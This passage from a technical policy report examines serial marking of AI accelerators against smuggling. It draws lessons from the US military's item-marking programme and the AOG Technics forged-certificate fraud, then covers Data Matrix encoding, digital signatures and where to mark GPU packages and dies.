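| Total | 122.0 million | 2.7 million |

That is about 2 per cent, though the total was uncertain. A departmental task force had estimated that 60 million old items needed marks, about half the figure GAO obtained. The registry listed 4.9 million old items, perhaps partly because of the virtual identifiers. The Defense Logistics Agency, which stores equipment for the rest of the department, had no marking machines, no instructions for marking each item and no plans to start. Suppliers did far better with new items, and by January 2012 more than 2,500 of them had registered over 11.5 million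 items, including government property in their care.

Suppliers spent about $30 to $50 on each new mark. Even $50 is less than 1 per cent of the value of one of the A100s that agents detained in New Jersey. Putting a label on a generator is easier than engraving a GPU package without damaging it, but the price is unlikely to stop a chip maker from marking its chips.

The department reported spending $219 million on the whole programme from 2004 to 2011, although the Army and Navy counted only part of their spending and the Defense Logistics Agency gave no figure. The task force estimated that the programme needed an investment of $3.2 billion and could then save $3 billion to $5 billion a year on maintenance. GAO was sceptical of the estimated savings because the task force had taken savings from five maintenance programmes that tracked items with other technologies and applied them to the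 department's entire maintenance budget.

GAO also found that many marks didn't work. The Marine Corps and Air Force reported that more than 10 per cent of the new suppliers' codes they examined were defective. Some were unreadable, some had missing or badly formatted data, and others held identifiers that nobody had registered. Army and Marine Corps officials said a defective code took 10 to 15 minutes on average to sort out. The department's contract inspectors relied on suppliers to provide scanners and couldn't read the codes if a supplier had none.

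The military's suppliers made these errors even though they had nothing to gain from an unreadable mark. A similar error rate would be a serious problem for chip inspections. A site with 10,000 accelerators would have 1,000 bad codes before anyone had cheated, so a smuggler's bad codes would hardly stand out. Chip factories would need much better quality control before inspectors could treat a bad code as a reason for suspicion.

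GAO closed five of its nine recommendations as implemented and the other four as not implemented. The department tightened its checks on suppliers and set numerical goals for old equipment. It never produced the better estimate of costs and benefits that GAO had requested, and officials said in 2018 that the programme had changed too much for that recommendation to apply. Without that estimate, it is hard to know whether the marks have saved more money than they cost.

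### AOG Technics

Jose Zamora ran AOG Technics, an aircraft parts broker, from a home office in Surrey. The company sold to airlines, repair shops and other brokers. It dealt mainly in parts for the CFM56, which the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud* describes as the world's most widely used commercial aircraft engine. CFM International, a joint venture of GE Aerospace and the French company Safran, makes the engine.

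According to the sentencing remarks by Picken, the judge in the case, an employee of the Portuguese airline TAP sent Zamora about 140 apparently genuine release certificates from January 2019 to March 2020. Zamora changed some of the details on the certificates and sent the altered versions to customers with parts of unknown origin. In April 2020 he began to make his own certificates with help from a Spanish graphic designer, who supplied an editable Safran certificate and matching fonts. He also forged 93 memos to make it look as though AOG had bought parts directly from Safran.

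AOG's customers received emails and documents from people such as "David Stevens", the quality director, and "Johnny Rico", a sales executive. These people seem to have been made up. The only people on the payroll were Zamora, his wife at the time, her brother and the family's nanny.

AOG sold 60,234 parts with false certificates to 50 customers for about £6.9 million, around 90 per cent of its revenue between January 2019 and July 2023. TAP, whose employee had supplied the early certificates, became a customer in April 2022 and bought more than half of the falsely certified parts. Its workshop installed parts from AOG in 52 engines, some of which belonged to other airlines such as easyJet. American Airlines found unapproved AOG parts in 28 engines, although it had bought the parts from other suppliers and never dealt with AOG. Ethiopian Airlines and Aero Norway also reported losses, so more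 than these 80 engines were probably affected worldwide.

The fraud was discovered through a small turbine part called a damper. In the first half of 2023, TAP and CFM International were discussing the correct configuration of these dampers. Around 21 June, TAP mentioned that it had also received some from AOG, supposedly new and with a Safran certificate, and sent the details. Safran replied that the person who had signed the certificate wasn't an employee. *AOG Technics Fraudster Gets Prison Sentence* (Broderick, 2026) traces the discovery to a TAP technician who questioned whether the part was what it was supposed to be.

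When TAP contacted AOG, "David Stevens" replied that it was "imperative" to return the parts for inspection. TAP quarantined them instead. In July, Safran confirmed that the certificates were forgeries, and TAP told Britain's Civil Aviation Authority. On 4 August, British and European regulators published warnings. The European notice asked aircraft owners and repair shops to search their records for anything from AOG, then ask the organisation named on each certificate whether it had issued that certificate.

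Anyone could have checked a certificate with its supposed issuer in 2019, because genuine issuers keep copies. The forgeries looked almost identical to real certificates, but they were exposed as soon as someone showed one to the issuer named on it. AOG's customers had generally trusted the certificates without asking the issuer.

The criminal case took another two and a half years. Investigators arrested Zamora in December 2023, and he admitted in a prepared statement that he was responsible for the false certificates. He pleaded guilty to fraudulent trading in December 2025. On 23 February 2026, Picken sentenced him to four years and eight months in prison and disqualified him from being a company director for eight years. Zamora maintained that he had believed the parts were airworthy, but Picken answered that nobody could know without genuine documents. Broderick reports no in-service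 incidents linked to the parts.

The marks on the parts seem to have had no role in the fraud or its discovery. Picken describes forged certificates, shipping memos and emails, but no altered part. Many of the parts were nuts, bolts, washers and seals, which often don't have individual serial numbers. The lack of serial numbers helped Zamora, who sometimes used one false certificate for several sales of the same type of part. If he had done this with discs that have serial numbers, a second buyer might have discovered that someone else already owned the disc with that number.

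A unique mark on every bolt would have exposed the fraud sooner only if customers had compared the marks with the manufacturer's records. Even that check would have missed any used Safran parts that Zamora passed off as new, because their marks would have been genuine. Picken couldn't establish whether the parts were new, and only a record of previous use could have exposed used ones. Since the case, an industry coalition has promoted digital records, including digital release certificates. These address the underlying weakness if they make checking with the issuer routine.

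### Buyers who want the history, and buyers who don't

Zamora's falsely certified parts cost an average of about £115 each, but airlines spent far more dealing with them. American Airlines spent $29.2 million, or more than $1 million for each affected engine, mostly on repairs and leasing replacement engines. TAP put its costs at about €6.6 million. Known losses across the industry came to £39.3 million, although Zamora's lawyer warned that some of this might be double-counted. Nobody had shown that any of the parts were defective. The airlines paid because regulators require them to remove unapproved parts, and because they couldn't know that the parts were safe.

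Airlines and part owners therefore do a lot of the aircraft system's policing for free. Dealers may want to hide a part's history, but the airline that eventually buys the part wants to see it. Parts without a manufacturer's certificate are harder to sell and fetch less, as Picken observes, so an honest owner looks after the records to protect the price.

The comparison with AI chips fails here, because an aircraft fraudster has to deceive the customer, while a chip smuggler's customer can help deceive everyone else. A smuggled H200 performs the same calculations as one with complete records, so its buyer doesn't need the chip's history to use it safely and has good reason to want that history erased.

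Smugglers' customers care about getting the right model, which is why the people who came to recover the SANDKYAN boards brought photographs. A permanent mark could reassure such a buyer, which might be a small reason not to grind it off. But the buyer can also plug in the GPU and test it, and doesn't need a record of previous owners to confirm the model.

Defenders of the analogy could reply that chip makers can make a chip's documented history valuable to owners of expensive hardware, who want warranties, repairs and a good resale price. A manufacturer could make all of these depend on a clean record. NVIDIA already refuses to support diverted systems, as its spokesperson told Gerut. If an accelerator with no legitimate history were worth much less, its owner would have a reason to preserve the mark and keep the register up to date.

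Rough arithmetic suggests that losing the warranty isn't enough to deter buyers of smuggled GPUs. If one GPU in twenty fails each year and replacing it costs the full original price, a three-year warranty is worth about 15 per cent of the price, whereas an engine disc without records loses nearly all of its value as an aircraft part. Losing 15 per cent would matter to a company choosing between two legal suppliers, but a company that can't legally buy the GPU at all would probably accept the loss. The scale of the alleged Super Micro scheme suggests that the lack of official support has not ended demand for smuggled servers.

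Repairs could matter more over several years. An independent workshop may be able to replace a connector or a power component, but a failed chip package is much harder to fix. If the manufacturer refuses to help, owners of smuggled hardware will have to buy spares or take parts from other machines. This makes smuggling more expensive but doesn't expose the hardware, because owners who know that the mark will identify a board as smuggled won't send it in for repair.

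Resale value would be the most useful incentive in countries that enforce the rules. A company buying used GPUs in Germany could look up their marks before paying, much as a car buyer checks a vehicle's identification number, and refuse any that the register listed as missing. But smugglers move chips to markets where buyers don't check. A low resale price in Germany matters little to an owner in Shenzhen who plans to run the GPUs until they wear out.

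The same incentives might work better on the first buyer, before the hardware disappears. A manufacturer could refuse to fill a customer's next order until the customer showed it the modules from the last one. A middleman who had resold them would then have to produce convincing substitutes or lose access to new stock. But the seller wants the next order too, as the allegations against Super Micro's co-founder illustrate.

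AOG's 50 customers had good reason to want genuine parts, yet four and a half years passed before one of them sent Safran a certificate to check. The holder of a smuggled accelerator will never ask NVIDIA to check it, so in a chip system officials or the manufacturer would have to do the checking that aviation can partly leave to buyers.

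## What the code should say and what a signature adds

An official who checks an accelerator will probably start by scanning its mark. The scan returns only the data the maker put into the code, and a Data Matrix code gets larger as it holds more data. An identifier alone fits in a square less than 4 mm wide. Adding a digital signature, which lets the official confirm that the maker issued the identifier, doubles the width. The signature is of limited use against smugglers because they usually have genuine codes to copy.

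### How a reader repairs a damaged code

GS1 (2018), which administers the company prefixes in shop bar codes, reproduces the size table from ISO/IEC 16022, the international standard for the Data Matrix. The table lists 24 square sizes, from 10×10 to 144×144 cells. The 18×18 size is a useful example because an accelerator identifier on its own would fit in it.

The solid L along two sides of the symbol shows which way up it is. Light and dark cells alternate along the other two sides so that the reader can count the rows and columns. A blank margin at least one cell wide surrounds the symbol. The border encloses 16×16 cells, or 256. Every eight cells form a codeword, a number from 0 to 255, so the symbol has 32 codewords. Eighteen of them hold the message and the other 14 are for error correction.

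Reed–Solomon error correction treats the 32 codewords as the coefficients of a polynomial. Its arithmetic has only 256 numbers, so every result is itself a possible codeword. The encoder chooses the 14 check codewords so that the polynomial equals zero at 14 agreed values. The reader evaluates the scanned polynomial at those values and accepts the message if every result is zero. Otherwise, it has 14 equations to solve. Each damaged codeword adds two unknowns, its position and its correct value, so the reader can repair up to seven. When it already knows which codewords are damaged, the limit rises to 11, which leaves three equations to check the repair.

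A single wrong cell is enough to spoil an eight-cell codeword. The reader can therefore recover from a blot that covers seven whole codewords, or 56 cells, but may fail if eight specks fall in eight different codewords. The border has no error correction, so filing along its L-shaped part can make a symbol unreadable even when every data cell is intact.

Error correction also makes small alterations hard. Any two valid messages in an 18×18 symbol differ in at least 15 of the 32 codewords. If a forger darkens a few cells to change one digit of a serial number, the reader will correct the change as if it were damage and return the original number. To get a different number, the forger must change at least eight codewords, and an engraving tool can't easily turn a dark cell light again. Grinding off the mark and engraving a new one would be simpler. Error correction doesn't prevent that, because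 the formula is public and ordinary label software will calculate the check codewords for an invented number.

### Maker, part number and serial number

Aerospace codes give the maker first, then the part number, then the serial number. NASA used to put the part number first, but changed the order in 2002 to match the US military's.

A short code identifies the maker. *MIL-STD-130N w/Change 1* (2012), an edition of the military marking standard, describes one common kind, the CAGE code. CAGE codes for American organisations have five characters, begin and end with a digit, and never include the letters I or O.

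*MIL-STD-130N* allows two forms of identifier. The shorter one joins a code for the agency that issued the maker's code, the maker's code itself and the serial number. Makers can use it if they never repeat a serial number across their whole range. The longer one adds the original part number, for makers that restart their serial numbers with each product. If someone later modifies the item and gives it a new part number, the standard requires the original to stay in the code so that the identifier does not change.

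Airlines have their own format, set out in *Spec 2000* (2023) from the trade group Airlines for America (A4A). *MIL-STD-130N* gives an example in which one symbol holds the maker and serial number, and a second symbol, on an optional separate label, holds the current part number. A workshop can then update the part number without changing the permanent identifier.

The shorter form would suit accelerators, since NVIDIA already describes its board serial numbers as globally unique. It would take up to 24 characters, with one for the issuing agency, five for the maker and up to 18 for the serial number.

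But there is a good case for including the part number too. An officer could then read it from the board without a connection to a register. In the Houston case, a permanent mark with a part number would have let agents name the model of their 23 unidentified baseboards. Part numbers are typically 15 to 21 characters long, according to NASA. With a 13-digit serial number like the one in NVIDIA's sample records, the whole identifier would have 34 to 40 characters and need a 22×22 symbol, which adds less than a millimetre to the mark's width.

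### Grading a mark before it leaves the factory

A code that scans on the factory's best reader may fail on a cheap one in a dim warehouse. Makers therefore use a calibrated instrument called a verifier to measure how much margin a mark has before it fails to scan. Under ISO/IEC 15415, the general standard for two-dimensional codes, the verifier scores properties such as contrast, damage to the border and unused error correction from 4 (best) to 0. The lowest score becomes the mark's grade.

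NASA required a grade of at least 3 when a part was new and accepted a 2 in service, because marks wear. An 18×18 symbol can survive seven damaged codewords, but under NASA's thresholds for unused error correction, a new one could have no more than three. A fourth would reduce its grade to 2. A new symbol that met the requirement could therefore survive damage to at least four more codewords in service.

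Direct part marks have to be graded differently from printed labels because they reflect light differently. Ink on a label is darker than the paper from any angle, but an engraved code is often the same metal throughout, and only its texture differs from the background. ISO/IEC 29158, *Bar code symbol quality test specification* (2025), explains that one texture may act as a mirror and send back a signal orders of magnitude stronger than scattered light. Dot peening also leaves separate dots where the L should be a continuous line. The standard therefore changes how the verifier sets image brightness and measures contrast, and adds a step that joins the dots. The report includes the lighting with the grade, since a mark that looks crisp under low-angle light may vanish under light from directly overhead.

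The aerospace standard AS9132 focuses more on the shape of the mark. It limits how far a dot may sit from the centre of its cell, for instance, and GS1 says a dot may be elongated by up to 20 per cent. Its European edition, *Data Matrix Quality Requirements for Parts Marking*, covers only metal parts, so it could apply to an accelerator's metal lid but not to bare silicon or a circuit board. *MIL-STD-130N* lets military suppliers qualify with a grade of 3 under the general standard, a grade of 2 under the guideline that became ISO/IEC 29158, or a visual pass under AS9132.

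Grading every code at the factory would catch many unreadable marks of the kind GAO's auditors heard about. But the grade doesn't show whether anyone has registered the number or who made the mark, so a forger with a good laser could still get a 4.

### How much room a signature takes

Every three capital letters or digits fit in two codewords, so a 24-character identifier takes 16 codewords. Switching into and out of this packed mode takes two more. The total of 18 exactly fills an 18×18 symbol, which is 3.6 mm wide if each cell is 0.2 mm. Military and airline formats also put a short label before each field to identify it. An 18×18 symbol has no room for these labels, so a maker that wanted them would need a 20×20 symbol, 4 mm wide.

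A digital signature is a string of bytes that the maker computes from the identifier and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature matches the identifier, but can't use that key to sign another identifier. An inspector's phone could store the public keys of every accelerator maker and check signatures without a network connection.

Ed25519, a widely used scheme, produces 64-byte signatures. Each byte takes one codeword, and two more codewords indicate the change of mode and the length. The identifier and signature together take 84 codewords, so they just fit in a 36×36 symbol, which holds 86.

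A large enough quantum computer could work out an Ed25519 secret key from the public one. Schemes designed to resist this have much longer signatures. A Falcon-512 signature is about 666 bytes, and one from ML-DSA-44, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2024, is 2,420 bytes. The table gives the smallest square symbol for each, without the blank margin.

| Contents | Codewords needed | Smallest symbol | Width with 0.2 mm cells | Width with 0.254 mm cells |
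|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier alone | 18 | 18×18 | 3.6 mm | 4.6 mm |
| With a 64-byte signature | 84 | 36×36 | 7.2 mm | 9.1 mm |
| With a 666-byte signature | 687 | 96×96 | 19.2 mm | 24.4 mm |
| With a 2,420-byte signature | 2,441 | None (the largest holds 1,558) | – | – |

The Data Matrix format lets a maker split the longest signature across two linked symbols, but each symbol would be more than 26 mm wide.

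The table includes the last column because 0.2 mm is close to the practical minimum cell size. According to NASA, hand-held readers generally can't read cells smaller than about 0.19 mm. NASA recommends at least 0.254 mm where a mark will suffer moderate damage and 0.508 mm in harsh conditions. GS1 also gives 0.254 mm as the minimum for most direct part marks, though it allows 0.1 mm on small surgical instruments. A server shelters the mark on an accelerator well, but not from someone trying to remove it.

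Adding the signature therefore makes the mark somewhat less durable. A 7.2 mm square could hold the identifier and its signature in 0.2 mm cells, or the identifier alone in cells twice as wide. NASA points out that a given scratch is more likely to damage over half of a small cell, which causes the reader to misread it. If the main worry is that smugglers will try to file the mark off, the wider cells may be the better use of the space.

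### Signatures that nobody can renew

An engraved signature stays the same even if cryptographers lose confidence in its scheme, whereas a website can replace its certificate. NASA's standard forbids additional marks without approval, partly because each new cut can weaken the part, and no maker could recall every accelerator in the world for engraving.

Quantum computers may arrive too late to forge signatures for accelerators that owners will scrap within a decade, but a thief who stole the maker's signing key could forge them immediately. An inspector then couldn't distinguish a code that the factory engraved in 2027 from one that a forger made later and dated 2027. Using a separate key for each production batch would limit the damage from a stolen key to one batch.

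A dated list of every identifier the maker has issued is a better safeguard. Whoever keeps the list can sign it again with a newer scheme whenever necessary, and a forged code that isn't on the list fails even if its signature appears valid. The inspector would then need access to the list, which gives up the main advantage of a signature. Still, this seems more sensible than engraving a 19 mm square on every accelerator.

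### What a signature catches

Suppose a group needs codes for 1,000 dummy modules. If it invents serial numbers, it can't sign them, so the first scan exposes the fraud. Changing the last digit of a genuine code also fails, because the signature covers every character. But if the group photographs 1,000 genuine codes and engraves exact copies, all 1,000 pass, because each copied signature matches the identifier copied with it.

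An inspector who can look numbers up in a register may not need a signature to catch the first two tricks. An invented number won't be in the register unless the forger happens to guess a real one. Guessing is easy when serial numbers run in order, since anyone who has seen 4,001 and 4,003 can guess 4,002, but it is practically impossible when the maker picks them at random. Eighteen random letters and digits allow about 10²⁸ combinations, so even a billion guesses would almost certainly miss every real number. A random serial number fits in the 3.6 mm symbol and gives an inspector with a network connection most of what a signature would.

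A signature doesn't prevent copying, which is the most likely problem. The group in the Super Micro case allegedly had the real servers before it sent them to China, so it could have photographed every code inside them. A dummy with a copy of one of those codes would still have passed a signature check.

A copied code is detectable only when the same identifier appears in two places. This check works well within a single site, because the second scan of the same code raises an alarm. A group therefore can't engrave one module's code on a thousand dummies, and needs a different genuine code for each. But a smuggler who has diverted 1,000 accelerators has 1,000 genuine codes to use.

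When the copy and the original are at different sites, the check works only if someone scans both. The inspector in Southeast Asia scans the copy, while the real module runs in a Chinese data centre whose owner does not intend to report its number. More inspections at the declared address won't help. The duplicate might surface if the original breaks and someone sends it for repair, or if a reseller posts a photograph of it. The dates of the sightings also matter. If the same code appears in Singapore and Frankfurt on one afternoon, at least one is a copy, but sightings six months apart could mean an honest sale that nobody recorded.

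The two codes are also identical, so they can't show which module is the original. Identifying it requires testing the hardware, for example with a key held inside the chip.

### What a stranger learns from a scan

Anyone who can see the mark can read it, including competitors, thieves and people browsing resellers' advertisements. If the mark is a short code that only points to a register entry, and the serial number is random, they learn only who made the item and whatever else is public in the register.

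Consecutive serial numbers also let outsiders estimate how many chips the maker has produced. If numbering starts at 1 and someone has seen a random sample of serial numbers, the standard estimate adds the highest number seen to that number divided by the sample size, then subtracts one. Photographs of five randomly chosen chips, the highest numbered 40,000, would suggest a total of about 48,000. Chip makers guard such figures, which is another reason to choose serial numbers at random.

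The alternative is a code that carries its own data. GS1 has standard fields for a product number, a production date and a serial number. Each codeword holds two digits, so all three fields, with a 13-digit serial number, take 21 codewords and fit in a 20×20 symbol. A customs officer could scan a supposed "adapter" and learn at once that it was a particular model of GPU. A thief could do the same, but a thief with access to the bare board could probably recognise the GPU anyway. Signing the data would bring the total to 87 codewords, one more than a 36×36 symbol can hold, so the signed version would need a larger symbol, 8 mm wide.

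The model and production date never change, so they are safe to engrave. Details such as the first buyer and the country where the accelerator is supposed to stay belong in the register, where somebody can correct them and control who reads them. If they were engraved, an officer could spot a diverted accelerator without looking anything up. But an honest resale would make both entries permanently wrong, and every later owner would have an accelerator that appeared to be stolen. Anyone with a phone could also see who had bought from whom.

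A maker that wants a signature could put it in a second symbol beside the first. The signature alone would still need a 36×36 symbol, so two symbols would take more room than a combined code. But the identifier could then have larger cells, and an official could still look it up if a scratch ruined the signature.

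## Where on the accelerator to put the mark, and by what method

An identifier 3.6 mm wide fits on almost any part of an accelerator, so space is rarely a constraint. The harder problem is that a mark placed where it is easy to read is also easy to separate from the silicon. The marking method also depends on the material, because a tool that safely marks a turbine disc can crack a chip.

### Three ways to make a cell

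According to Assembly Magazine, a dot-peening machine uses compressed air or an electromagnet to drive a carbide- or diamond-tipped stylus into the surface. The stylus pushes the metal aside, leaving a small pit that reflects light differently from the flat metal around it. Each pit is one cell of the code. Mobility Engineering Technology reports that the robots used on aircraft engine parts usually carry dot-peening heads, and that the process causes relatively little stress in the part.

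The military marking specification on eMilSpec (2006) sets the usual depth of a dot-peened pit at 0.025 to 0.05 mm, with a limit of 0.1 mm. The stylus has a 135-degree conical point with a tip radius of at least 0.38 mm. At the usual depth, it makes pits about 0.27 to 0.4 mm wide, which is too wide for the 0.2 mm cells of the smallest accelerator codes. NASA gives 0.56 mm as a typical cell size for dot peening, which makes an 18×18 symbol about 10 mm wide.

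Dot peening needs a ductile surface, one that can change shape without breaking. The same specification includes a bend test in which the outer face of a marked metal sample typically has to stretch by 20 per cent without showing any cracks at 100 times magnification. A silicon die would shatter long before that point. Silicon hardly yields at room temperature, so a blow from a hard point starts cracks instead of making a clean pit. Assembly Magazine lists glass among the surfaces that dot peening can mark, so a readable code can be made in a brittle material. But surface damage to a pane of glass may be harmless, whereas a crack in a die can grow as the chip heats and cools until it reaches the circuits.

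A laser forms the mark's cells with heat. Low power only discolours the surface, higher power melts it (etching), and still higher power vaporises material (engraving). NASA puts the greatest practical depth for laser etching at 0.076 mm, though Moss and colleagues say it generally stops at 0.025 mm. Lasers can mark metals, ceramics, many plastics and silicon if the operator picks a suitable wavelength. Moss and colleagues warn that the heat can spread cracks through brittle materials and make thin metal curl.

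Electrochemical etching uses a stencil, a salt solution and a low-voltage current. Direct current dissolves the metal exposed by the stencil, and alternating current darkens it. The method suits very hard metal, according to the table of methods on eMilSpec, but it doesn't work on material that doesn't conduct electricity. NASA's *Process Specification for Part Marking* (2019) calls it "non-injurious" but warns against letting the solution get trapped in crevices. On an accelerator, the solution could get trapped in the gap between the package and the board, which contains thousands of tiny solder joints. Each serial number also needs its own stencil.

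The table compares the three methods, using dimensions from NASA's Data Matrix standard and costs from a Defense Department survey that Moss and colleagues reproduced in 2013. The survey lists the third method simply as chemical etching.

| Method | Greatest depth | Thinnest suitable part | Typical cell | Cost of marking in-house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot peening | 0.10 mm | 1.0 mm | 0.56 mm | $10,000 machine, then $0.10 a mark |
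| Laser etching | 0.08 mm | 0.76 mm | 0.25 mm | $25,000 laser, then $0.20 a mark |
| Electrochemical etching | 0.05 mm | 0.51 mm | 0.25 mm with a photographic stencil | $3,000 of equipment, then $0.50 a mark |

### Marks as controlled defects

NASA's standard treats any mark that cuts, melts or dents a surface as a "controlled defect". In most cases the mark may go no deeper than a tenth of the part's thickness, and the figures in the third column are based on that limit. On parts whose failure would be dangerous, NASA prefers methods that add material, such as ink or a bonded coating. An engineer who wants to cut into such a part must document the choice and get approval.

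NASA's *Application of Data Matrix Identification Symbols to Aerospace Parts* (2008), the handbook that accompanies the standard, states that the codes can go on most aerospace materials without affecting performance. But NASA removed electronic parts from the standard in 2007, citing electrostatic discharge (a spark of static electricity that can destroy a circuit) and damage to components. The aircraft rules are therefore useful for an accelerator's metalwork but don't cover its chips.

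NASA's 2019 specification allows small electronic parts to go unmarked if they are kept in a labelled bag, and parts with serial numbers each need their own bag. A smuggler could swap a bag even more easily than a sticker.

### Places to read with the cooler on

The server's chassis is the easiest place to mark, but also the easiest part to separate from the silicon. The chassis is made of sheet steel or aluminium, has plenty of bare surface and stays fairly cool. Dot peening might be too rough for it, because server cases often use metal about 1 mm thick, which is NASA's minimum for that method. A laser would mark it easily.

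The module board is a better place for the mark. It consists of copper wiring between layers of glass-fibre cloth and epoxy resin, so neither a stylus nor an electrochemical etcher works on it. NASA's 2019 specification allows engraving in reinforced laminates only if they are at least 1.5 mm thick, twice the minimum for metal. Even a thick board may have wiring just under the surface, which engraving could damage.

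A laser can write a code in the solder mask, the coloured coating that protects the board's copper wiring, without reaching the copper. Electronics makers already put Data Matrix codes on ordinary circuit boards this way. The coating is only a few hundredths of a millimetre thick, so a smuggler could scrape the code off with a knife, but this would leave a scar, which peeling off a sticker usually doesn't. An inspector may be able to read a code near the edge of the board with the cooler still attached, though cold plates and hoses could get in the way in a liquid-cooled server.

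A mark on the module doesn't show whether the package soldered to its board has been replaced. A repair workshop with a hot-air machine can remove a working package and solder a dead one in its place without changing the code on the board. NASA's 2019 specification doesn't require a separate mark on a part that is permanently attached to something else by welding, brazing or soldering, so by that reasoning the module's mark would also cover the package. The exemption is sensible for a spacecraft, where nobody profits from removing the parts, but it doesn't suit a package that a workshop can swap.

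### Lids, frames and the package base

Most processors for ordinary servers have a lid, a metal plate that covers the silicon and spreads its heat. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs mostly seem not to have one. In publicity photographs of the A100, H100 and Blackwell packages, the backs of the dies are bare, and a metal frame runs around the edge to keep the package flat. A dimensioned package drawing would be better evidence, because the photographs may show early samples. The design can also change from one generation to the next, so anyone planning to engrave a number in the lid of every accelerator would first need to check which models have one.

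If there is no lid, the metal available is the frame, which may be only a few millimetres wide. Dot peening wouldn't work because its 10 mm code wouldn't fit. Under NASA's 2019 rules, stamped and engraved marks must also be at least 12.7 mm from the edge of a part unless an engineer approves otherwise, and no point on such a narrow frame is that far from an edge. A laser could write the code as a rectangle, which NASA's standard suggests for narrow surfaces. A rectangular Data Matrix of 12×36 cells holds the 24-character identifier and, with 0.2 mm cells, measures 2.4 by 7.2 mm. A signature wouldn't fit unless the frame were much wider.

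A lid has more room, but its top presses against the cooler, so the code would have to go near the rim, away from the main path for heat. The factory could dot-peen or electrochemically etch a thick lid before fitting it. Dot-peening it afterwards would send each blow towards the dies. Lids and frames are often copper thinly plated with nickel, and NASA requires a new protective coat wherever a mark cuts through the old one, to prevent corrosion. A faint laser discolouration might avoid cutting through the plating, but it would be easier to polish away.

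Glue holds both the lid and the frame in place. Hobbyists regularly remove the lids from desktop processors to improve cooling, and some of the processors survive, so a criminal workshop could readily substitute a die. A mark on the frame may therefore be no harder to transfer than a mark on the board, even though it is closer to the silicon.

The package base is more promising. It is a small, dense circuit board of resin and copper underneath the dies. Its underside is covered with electrical contacts, but the top may have free space between the frame and either the edge or the dies. A shallow laser mark or ink would suit the material. Intel already marks many of its processor packages in production with a two-dimensional code that owners can scan to get the serial number.

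A mark on the base is well protected against transfer to other silicon, though it is as easy to copy as any other mark. To reuse a marked base, a forger would have to detach the dies, which sit on thousands of microscopic connections with hard epoxy filling the gaps between them. Removing the dies intact and mounting others would take equipment like a packaging factory's.

Reading it is awkward because an inspector has to unbolt the cooler, clean off the old thermal paste, apply new paste and put everything back. If that took 20 minutes per module, a site with 10,000 modules would need more than 3,300 hours of work. NASA's standard describes readers that use X-rays, ultrasound or magnetism to find codes under paint. But a thick copper cold plate with water in it is a much harder obstacle than paint, and nothing in the standard suggests that these readers could find a faint laser mark under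 one.

### The back of the die

Modern processors sit face down, with their circuits towards the package base and plain silicon on top. On a package without a lid, this silicon is exposed and can be marked. Photographs of NVIDIA's consumer graphics chips show the company's name, the model and a lot code on the bare back of the die, so marking a large GPU die there is already routine. Replacing the lot code with a unique identifier would mostly require sending the laser a different file for each die.

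A Blackwell die has more than enough room for the mark. Each die is near the limit of what a lithography machine can print, about 858 square millimetres, so a 3.6 mm symbol would cover 1.5 per cent of it and the 7.2 mm symbol with a signature would cover 6 per cent. A Blackwell GPU has two compute dies, and a maker that wanted to bind the identifier to the whole GPU would have to mark both.

Even NASA's rules for metal would rule out dot peening the silicon, because they require a thickness of at least 1.0 mm and a full-thickness 300 mm wafer is only 0.78 mm thick. A laser's wavelength also matters more on silicon than on steel. Infrared light at 1,064 nanometres, a common choice for marking metal, penetrates about a millimetre into silicon at room temperature, so some of it could pass through a die and heat the circuits on the far side. Silicon absorbs green light at 532 nanometres within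 a micrometre or two, which keeps the heat near the surface.

Heat from the working chip is a minor concern. NASA's standard says not to put marks near strong heat sources, but it was written with engines in mind, and its hottest test is at 1,093°C. A GPU die runs at around a tenth of that or less. The mark would also leave tiny gaps in the contact between die and cooler. If the mark's cells are 5 micrometres deep and filled with thermal paste with a conductivity of 5 watts per metre-kelvin, and each square millimetre of the die gives off 1 watt, the extra temperature rise is 1°C (heat flow per unit area times depth, divided by conductivity). A chip designer would prefer to avoid that rise, but it isn't a reason to abandon the mark.

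Cracks are the real danger. When a package cools after assembly, the base shrinks more than the silicon and bends the die into a slight dome, which stretches the back. That is the worst side on which to have a crack. For a shallow surface crack of depth *a*, the stress at which a brittle material breaks is roughly

*K* / (1.12 × √(π*a*)),

where *K* is the material's toughness, about 0.9 megapascals times the square root of a metre for silicon. A crack 1 micrometre deep gives a breaking stress of around 450 megapascals. At 25 micrometres, the usual limit for laser etching in metal, it falls to about 90, and at 100 micrometres, the limit for dot peening, to about 45. The strength depends on the square root of the depth, so making a crack four times as deep halves it.

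These estimates assume sharp cracks as deep as the mark. A well-made laser mark with a rounded bottom should do less harm, but it could do more if the sudden heating drives cracks below the visible groove. To find out, a chip maker would have to break some marked and unmarked dies under the same load. The calculation suggests making the mark as shallow as a camera can still read, but a shallower mark is easier to remove. A fraudster could polish off a mark 2 micrometres deep and engrave another, and the die might still work.

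If the factory grinds the top of the package flat after mounting the dies, it has to laser the mark after grinding, which would remove any earlier mark. A mistake at that stage can ruin a nearly finished package with eight memory stacks on it.

### How chip factories keep track of dies now

Chip makers have used Data Matrix codes for decades, but mostly on whole wafers. NASA's aircraft standard lists several specifications from SEMI, the semiconductor equipment industry's trade association. SEMI T2 covers matrix codes on wafers, T7 covers codes on the back of wafers polished on both sides, and T9 covers the metal strips that support some chips during packaging. Factory machines read these codes to identify each wafer or strip.

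A wafer's code is usually near the rim, where there are no complete dies, so it ends up as scrap when a saw cuts the wafer apart. After that, a die is identified by its wafer's number and its position on that wafer, which can normally be looked up only in the factory's database. Siemens' *Why traceability matters* (2026) describes SEMI T23, a standard for tracking individual device identifiers from manufacture through testing and assembly to the customer. It says that most factories still use tracking designed for simpler products, and that tracking by lot loses a die's details once the wafer is cut. Siemens sells software for this kind of tracking, so it has a reason to make existing systems sound bad.

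An accelerator maker that wants a mark on the package to identify particular silicon needs accurate records of what each package contains. During assembly, someone has to record the package's code, the two dies inside it and the two wafers they came from, because nobody can work out that link later by looking at the outside.

### Writing a different number in every die

A factory can also build the identifier into the die if it has a tool that can vary the pattern from one die to the next. An electron-beam machine can, because it draws on the wafer from a computer file rather than a fixed template.

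Multibeam's *Security Lithography* (2020) presents a plan for doing this commercially. David Lam, who runs the Silicon Valley company, recommended putting the identifier in the lowest layer of vias, the small vertical metal plugs that connect one layer of wiring to the next. In the simplest version, a via at an agreed spot means 1 and a missing via means 0. Sixty-four spots give about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ different numbers, and a small circuit can read the number. Nobody could change it in a finished chip without cutting into the wiring. Lam's *Multicolumn e-beam lithography (MEBL) for IC traceability* (2020) follows the process from chip design to a verification test.

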